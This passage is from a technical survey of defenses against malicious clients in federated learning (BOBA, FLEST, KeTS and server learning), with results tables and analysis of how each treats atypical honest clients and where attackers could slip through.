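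In the earlier three-class example, the method correctly estimates the C specialist's shares as 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, provided the server has examples of C. No share is negative, so the specialist gets the same weight as any other accepted client. The attacker, which labels its C examples as A, also passes, but the method removes most of the harm. If the server has found the right plane, the point on it nearest to the attacker's update corresponds to shares of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which matches the update an honest client with no C examples would send.

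This works because a wrong label on a C input pushes the model in a direction that no mixture of correct gradients can produce. In the version of the example where the model can learn only how common each class is, labeling C examples as A has the same effect as holding more A examples, so BOBA would accept the attacker's update unchanged.

### Losing a class without losing much accuracy

Bao and He tested BOBA on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and AG-News, a collection of news articles on four topics. Each honest client held only a few classes. The server had 20 examples of each class for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 30 for AG-News.

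Besides overall accuracy, they measured the largest recall drop. Recall is the share of a class's test examples that the model classifies correctly, and the largest drop is the biggest fall in any class compared with plain averaging. The table shows accuracy in per cent, then the largest recall drop in percentage points, when every client is honest.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | AG-News |
|---|---|---|---|
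| Plain average | 90.7 / – | 70.2 / – | 88.3 / – |
| Training on server data alone | 82.4 / 17.9 | 23.4 / 63.0 | 81.2 / 12.8 |
| Krum | 42.4 / 93.9 | 32.6 / 80.8 | 65.6 / 89.9 |
| Rejection by loss | 88.9 / 24.8 | 69.4 / 7.3 | 85.2 / 20.3 |
| BOBA | 90.5 / 4.5 | 69.6 / 2.6 | 88.3 / 0.4 |

Rejection by loss evaluates each client's model on the server's examples and drops the clients with the highest losses, 16 of the 100 on the image datasets and 60 of the 160 on AG-News. On MNIST, it lowered overall accuracy by less than two points, but accuracy on one digit fell by almost 25 points. A missing class doesn't explain this drop, because the server's examples covered every class equally. The result is some of the most direct evidence that loss scores can hurt the clients who hold a particular class while overall accuracy remains high.

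Bao and He then added 15 attackers (about 13% of all clients) to the image datasets and 54 (about 25%) to AG-News. The attackers sent large random updates, reversed and enlarged the honest average, or shifted their updates slightly within the honest range. BOBA's accuracy under the worst of these attacks was 90.5% on MNIST, 68.2% on CIFAR-10 and 87.9% on AG-News. The next best method, Multi-Krum, reached 89.2%, 54.8% and 77.0%. Rejection by loss fell to 23.3% on CIFAR-10 and 24.8% on AG-News. The main comparison doesn't include FLTrust.

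None of these attacks targets BOBA itself. Bao and He point out that any rule that treats honest clients fairly must accept an attacker who behaves exactly like one. If 15 attackers among 115 clients all pretended to hold only 1s, they would raise the share of 1s in the average from 10% to about 22%.

The lenient threshold allows a much worse attack, in which an attacker sends a gradient that corresponds to a share of 5.5 for the 1s and −0.5 for each of the other nine digits. BOBA would accept this update because the shares add up to 1 and none is below −0.5. With 15 such attackers, the average would be the same as for data with 80% 1s and about 2% of each other digit. A stricter threshold would limit this attack, but it would also reject more honest clients whose shares the server had estimated badly.

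### BOBA with a missing class or different features

BOBA can't calculate class shares unless the server has a gradient for every class. Suppose the server in the three-class example has no C examples and uses only A and B. BOBA's first guess is then a line through the A and B gradients instead of a plane through all three. The nearest point on that line to the C specialist's update is halfway between A and B. BOBA would accept the specialist but discard everything its update contained about C, whereas FLTrust kept about a quarter of that signal. Refitting could turn the line towards the clients' gradients, but a line still can't represent three classes.

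The server could instead stop after step 3, which needs only a first guess from the root data. Bao and He tested this shortcut on Spambase, a dataset of emails, with 12 honest clients and three attackers. The model still reached 93.4% accuracy without an attack, but only 39.4% when the attackers reversed their updates. Without the class shares, the server can't detect a huge malicious update that lies in the right space.

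The BOBA paper also tests a version that keeps the first guess and never refits it to the clients' gradients. This version reached about 85% accuracy with or without attackers, barely above the 84.2% from training on the server's examples alone. Refitting therefore keeps BOBA from being limited by its small root dataset.

The theory gives a similar picture. The bound on the error in BOBA's average contains the server's data only in the term

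2β(1 + c|p_min|)(√c ε_s + δ_s)

where β is the fraction of malicious clients, p_min is the threshold of −0.5, ε_s is the sampling error in the server's class gradients, and δ_s limits how far the true class gradients lie from the honest average. The term is zero when there are no attackers, unlike the lasting error that mismatched root data can cause in FLTrust.

The bound assumes that the server's examples of each class look like the clients' examples, so it doesn't cover feature mismatch. It also doesn't cover clients whose features differ from one another. If some clients photograph cars in snow and most don't, their gradient for cars will lie partly outside the space that BOBA finds. The server would keep these clients' updates but remove the part specific to snow.

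Bao and He note that the mixture can be over something other than classes. For example, cars in snow and cars on dry roads could be separate components, each with its own gradient. But somebody would have to know that snow matters and give the server examples of both.

BOBA's guarantee also requires any n − 2f honest clients to cover all the classes between them. With 100 honest clients, 15 attackers and f = 16, any 83 honest clients must do so, and the guarantee fails if 17 or fewer honest clients hold a particular class. BOBA is therefore well suited to a client with an unusual mixture of common classes, but its guarantee does not cover the only hospital with scans of a rare disease, because the server may treat that hospital's gradient as one of the f outliers when it refits the space.

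### FLEST: trust in the root data or in the largest group

FLEST (2023) keeps FLTrust's score and adds a second one that doesn't use the root data. In each round, the server works as follows:

1. It calculates a trust score TSᵢ for every client, exactly as in FLTrust.
2. It sorts the client updates into ten clusters with k-means, a method that repeatedly assigns each update to the nearest cluster centre and then recalculates the centres.
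3. It assumes that the largest cluster is honest. Each client's confidence score CSᵢ is the cosine between its update and the mean of that cluster, with negative values set to zero.
4. It sorts the trust scores and averages the middle half of them, then does the same with the confidence scores. A trust ratio t between 0 and 1 compares the two averages, and it falls when trust scores are generally low.
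5. It combines the scores into STSᵢ = t·TSᵢ + (1 − t)·CSᵢ, rescales every update to the length of the reference update, and averages the updates with these combined scores as weights.

Averaging only the middle half makes the ratio less sensitive to a few extreme scores. If eight of ten clients have trust scores of 0.6 and two attackers have 0, the ordinary mean is 0.48, but the middle half averages 0.6, so the root data keep their influence. If the root data are badly biased, and two clients that happen to match them score 0.9 while the other eight score 0.05, the ordinary mean is 0.22. The middle half averages 0.05, which shows more clearly that most clients don't match the root data.

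The FLEST paper repeats FLTrust's bias test on four datasets. On MNIST with skewed clients (q = 0.5), FLEST reached 94% accuracy under the Trim attack at a bias of 0.8, one point less than with unbiased root data. Under the adaptive attack at the same bias, it was 41% more accurate than FLTrust.

If FLTrust's accuracy fell to 10% here, as it did for Cao and colleagues, FLEST's lead of 41 percentage points would give it an accuracy of about 51%. That is far better than guessing, but the model would still be badly damaged. On MNIST with evenly spread clients, FLEST's accuracy began to fall noticeably once the bias exceeded 0.6, whereas FLTrust's began to fall at a bias of 0.4.

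Without attackers, FLEST matched federated averaging on all four datasets even when the root data came entirely from one class. FLTrust collapsed with such root data, probably more because of the weights it gave the clients than because of short reference updates. FLEST uses the same rescaling as FLTrust, so it should have collapsed too if short reference updates were the main cause.

The trust ratio averaged between 60% and 80% when the bias was small and between 20% and 50% when it was very high. A low ratio can therefore be a sign of biased root data, and the FLEST paper suggests that a server could collect new root data whenever the ratio drops below a chosen limit. But clients with heavily skewed data could also lower the ratio, even if the root data matched their combined data perfectly.

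### The largest cluster can be the wrong one

FLEST helps atypical honest clients much less than typical ones. In the three-client example, the typical client and the attacker would form the largest cluster because their updates are similar. They would each have a confidence score of 0.99, while the C specialist would have 0.21. The specialist's weight was 8% under FLTrust, and the confidence scores would raise it only to about 10% even if the server ignored the root data. A client that disagrees with both the root data and the majority loses influence whether the ratio favors the root data or the confidence scores.

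FLEST assumes that fewer than half of the clients are malicious, but even then the largest cluster may not be honest, because skewed data can split the honest clients into several clusters. Suppose 20 of 100 clients are malicious, and the 80 honest clients fall into ten groups of about eight according to their most common class. If the 20 attackers sent nearly identical updates, they would form the largest cluster, and the server would then give honest clients confidence scores according to how closely they agreed with the attackers.

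The Krum attack produces this kind of tight cluster, but FLEST's tests covered only label flipping, the Trim attack and the adaptive attack. The adaptive attack was designed against FLTrust, and the FLEST paper acknowledges that an attack aimed at FLEST itself might be stronger. FLEST's convergence proof does not cover biased root data, because it keeps FLTrust's assumption that the root data match the clients' data.

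### KeTS: each client's own past as the reference

In KeTS (kernel-based trust segmentation, 2025), the server stores each client's updates and compares new ones with that client's earlier ones, rather than with root data or the majority of clients. An honest client trains on much the same data every round, and the global model usually changes little between rounds, so the client's successive updates should be related. An attacker who builds a harmful update from scratch each round is more likely to produce abrupt changes. The server turns these comparisons into a trust score for each client.

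The server then has to decide which scores are too low. KeTS uses kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve over every score and adds the curves together. Groups of similar scores form hills, and the server can divide the clients at the valleys between them without knowing in advance how many clients are malicious.

For example, six clients might have scores of 0.90, 0.88, 0.85, 0.70, 0.30 and 0.25. If the bell curves have a standard deviation of 0.1, the first four scores merge into one hill and the last two form another. The honest client at 0.70 is an outlier, but it stays on the same side of the valley as the other honest clients. With a standard deviation of 0.03, that client would form its own hill, and the server might exclude it. The width of the curves therefore determines how much variation the server tolerates among honest clients.

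The KeTS paper compares KeTS with Krum, trimmed mean, the median and FLTrust. Averaged over the attacks, KeTS beat the best of these defenses by more than 24% on MNIST and more than 14% on Fashion-MNIST. The MNIST result is hard to reconcile with the original FLTrust experiments, where FLTrust's error rate on MNIST with unbiased root data was at most 0.06 under any attack, which leaves no room for a 24% lead. Either the KeTS tests were much harder, or FLTrust performed worse in them for some other reason, such as poorer root data or different training settings.

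A score based on a client's past is fair to clients that are unusual in a constant way. The C specialist trains on mostly C examples in every round, so its updates should be about as steady as anyone else's. A client that has mislabelled its C examples since the first round should also have steady updates, because it trains on the same false labels every time and has no honest past to compare with. KeTS would probably give all three clients in the example similar scores, which protects the specialist but also lets the attacker's updates influence the model.

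An attacker could also change its updates gradually, so that no single step looks suspicious, or leave and rejoin under a new identity. The server cannot easily judge any new client, honest or malicious, because it has nothing to compare the client's first update with.

Conversely, honest clients whose data change can lose trust under KeTS. The clients that switched to house numbers in the test by Choi and colleagues would suddenly send updates unlike their earlier ones, just when they had something new to contribute. How soon they regained trust would depend on how long the server kept judging them by their old updates.

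Even clients whose data doesn't change can look erratic. A client with only a few examples may send noisy updates. If the server picks ten of 100 clients per round, a client waits an average of ten rounds between updates, and the global model may change a lot in that time. Clients that take part less often, such as phones that are rarely charged and connected to Wi-Fi, could then lose trust for reasons unrelated to their data.

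### Server learning: training on imperfect root data

Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning*, treat the server as one more learner that is certain to be honest. After combining the clients' updates in each round, the server trains the resulting model on its own data. The full procedure has four steps:

1. The server filters the client updates. An angle filter removes updates whose cosine with the root data's descent direction is negative. A loss filter instead scores each update gᵢ by −gᵢ · ∇f₀(w) − ρ‖gᵢ‖², where f₀ is the loss on the root data, and removes the lowest-scoring half. This score is an approximation of Zeno's.
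2. It takes the geometric median of the remaining models, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them.
3. It limits the length of the resulting change to the global model.
4. It trains the new model for two passes through the root data, with a weight that controls how strongly those data affect the model.

The geometric median tolerates attackers as long as they make up fewer than half of the clients left after filtering. The filter is meant to restore an honest majority when attackers outnumber honest clients. If 12 of 20 clients are malicious and the filter removes ten of them, only two of the remaining ten clients are malicious.

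Few other tests use root data that differ this much from the clients' data. In the first experiment, the clients held handwritten letters and digits from EMNIST, which Mai and colleagues used with 45 classes. The server had 900 computer-generated characters in a cursive font, 20 per class, in four sizes and at five angles. Many EMNIST classes mix capital and small letters, but the server's characters showed only one form for each class. In the second experiment, the clients held CIFAR-10 and the server had 900 photographs from STL-10, with 100 for each of nine classes and none for the tenth, frogs. The root data combined feature mismatch, a small sample and, in the second experiment, a missing class. Training on the root data alone gave an accuracy of about 22% in each experiment.

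The EMNIST experiments had 450 clients and the CIFAR-10 experiments had 1,000, and 20 took part in each round. Half of the attackers reversed their updates and multiplied them by a random factor, while the other half trained on false labels. The table shows accuracy in per cent with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1. The weight was 0.1 where the server trained on its own data.

| Dataset | Server training | Loss filter | No attackers | 30% attackers | 60% attackers |
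|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | No | No | 85.0 | 81.5 | 4.8 |
| EMNIST | No | Yes | 84.1 | 67.1 | 2.2 |
| EMNIST | Yes | No | 84.9 | 81.7 | 7.8 |
| EMNIST | Yes | Yes | 83.5 | 83.3 | 77.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | No | No | 71.4 | 61.4 | 11.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | No | Yes | 67.4 | 52.0 | 11.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | No | 71.1 | 61.5 | 12.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | Yes | 67.8 | 64.7 | 44.6 |

When 60% of clients were attackers, filtering and server training each failed alone but worked well together on EMNIST, where accuracy was only about eight points lower than in an undefended run without attackers. On CIFAR-10, the combination prevented a complete collapse, but accuracy still fell by more than a third. When 30% of clients were attackers, the geometric median alone did nearly as well as the full method.

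Filtering without server training worsened results at 30%. Mai and colleagues attribute this to the loss of honest updates that the geometric median would otherwise have used. The reason server training improves the same filter so much is less obvious.

One possible reason is that the server's model soon fits its own 900 examples, so the root gradient becomes short and the length penalty dominates the score. The filter would then mostly remove long updates. The attackers that reversed their updates also multiplied them by a factor between 0.1 and 10.1, which made about nine in ten of these updates longer. If this explanation is right, the results are weaker evidence of how well a server can judge clients with mismatched root data, and an attacker could evade the filter by keeping its updates short. Ranking the clients by update length alone would be a simple test of this explanation.

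### When the angle filter rejects everyone

When the root data is mismatched, the angle filter can lower accuracy even without attackers. On EMNIST with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.3 and server training at a weight of 1, accuracy was 85.5% without the filter and 61.1% with it when every client was honest. With 30% attackers, accuracy was 35.6%.

Mai and colleagues explain that the server's training had trapped the model at a point that suited the cursive characters but not the clients' handwriting. Client updates that would have moved the model away from that point conflicted with the server's direction, so the filter eventually removed them all. The effect was erratic, since doubling the server's weight to 2, with the same clients and no attackers, brought accuracy back to 82.9%.

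The loss filter always keeps half of the clients, so it can't block all of them. But it also always removes half, even when none are malicious, and the honest clients it removes are those that score worst on the root data. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, a client with many frog photographs would be likely to be removed. Mai and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so the model could have become much worse at recognising frogs without a clear change in the reported results.

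The geometric median also disadvantages atypical clients. In the three-client example, if the server skips the filter, the geometric median is the typical client's update, the same result as if the C specialist and the attacker had not taken part. If the server uses the filter, the filter would remove the specialist first, because the specialist's update lowers the loss on the A and B examples least.

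Server training also pulls the model towards the root data, much as BR-DRAG does. On CIFAR-10 with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, no filter and no attackers, raising the server's weight from 0.05 to 2 lowered accuracy from 71.6% to 67.7%. Too little server training also hurt accuracy when most clients were attackers. On EMNIST with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.3 and 60% attackers, the full method with the loss filter reached 20.7% accuracy at a weight of 0.05 and 74.7% at 0.1. The server would have to choose the weight without knowing how many clients are attackers or how much its data differs from the clients' data.

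### What gets an update accepted

The four methods differ in what an attacker has to copy, and in what an honest client with unusual data still has to do.

| Method | What an attacker must imitate | What an atypical honest client still needs |
|---|---|---|
| BOBA | A mixture of the class gradients, with no share below the threshold | The same features as other clients within each class, and no class that too few others hold |
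| FLEST | The reference update or the largest cluster | An update that roughly agrees with one of them |
| KeTS | A client whose updates change steadily | Stable data and regular participation |
| Server learning with the loss filter | A fairly short update that lowers the loss on the root data | A place in the better half on the root data, and an update near those of the other accepted clients |

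KeTS is the easiest to satisfy for an attacker who is willing to mislabel the same examples in every round. To satisfy BOBA, the attacker also needs to estimate the class gradients, but a few correctly labelled examples of each class are enough for that. Under FLEST, a group of attackers can create the cluster they want to resemble. Server learning keeps its root data secret, but an attacker could guess that a clean model's loss on ordinary examples is a fair substitute.

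The best method for an honest client depends on why its data is unusual. A hospital with a rare mixture of common diseases would do best under BOBA, while one whose scanner produces different-looking images would have a better chance under KeTS. That advantage might not last if the hospital replaced its scanner.
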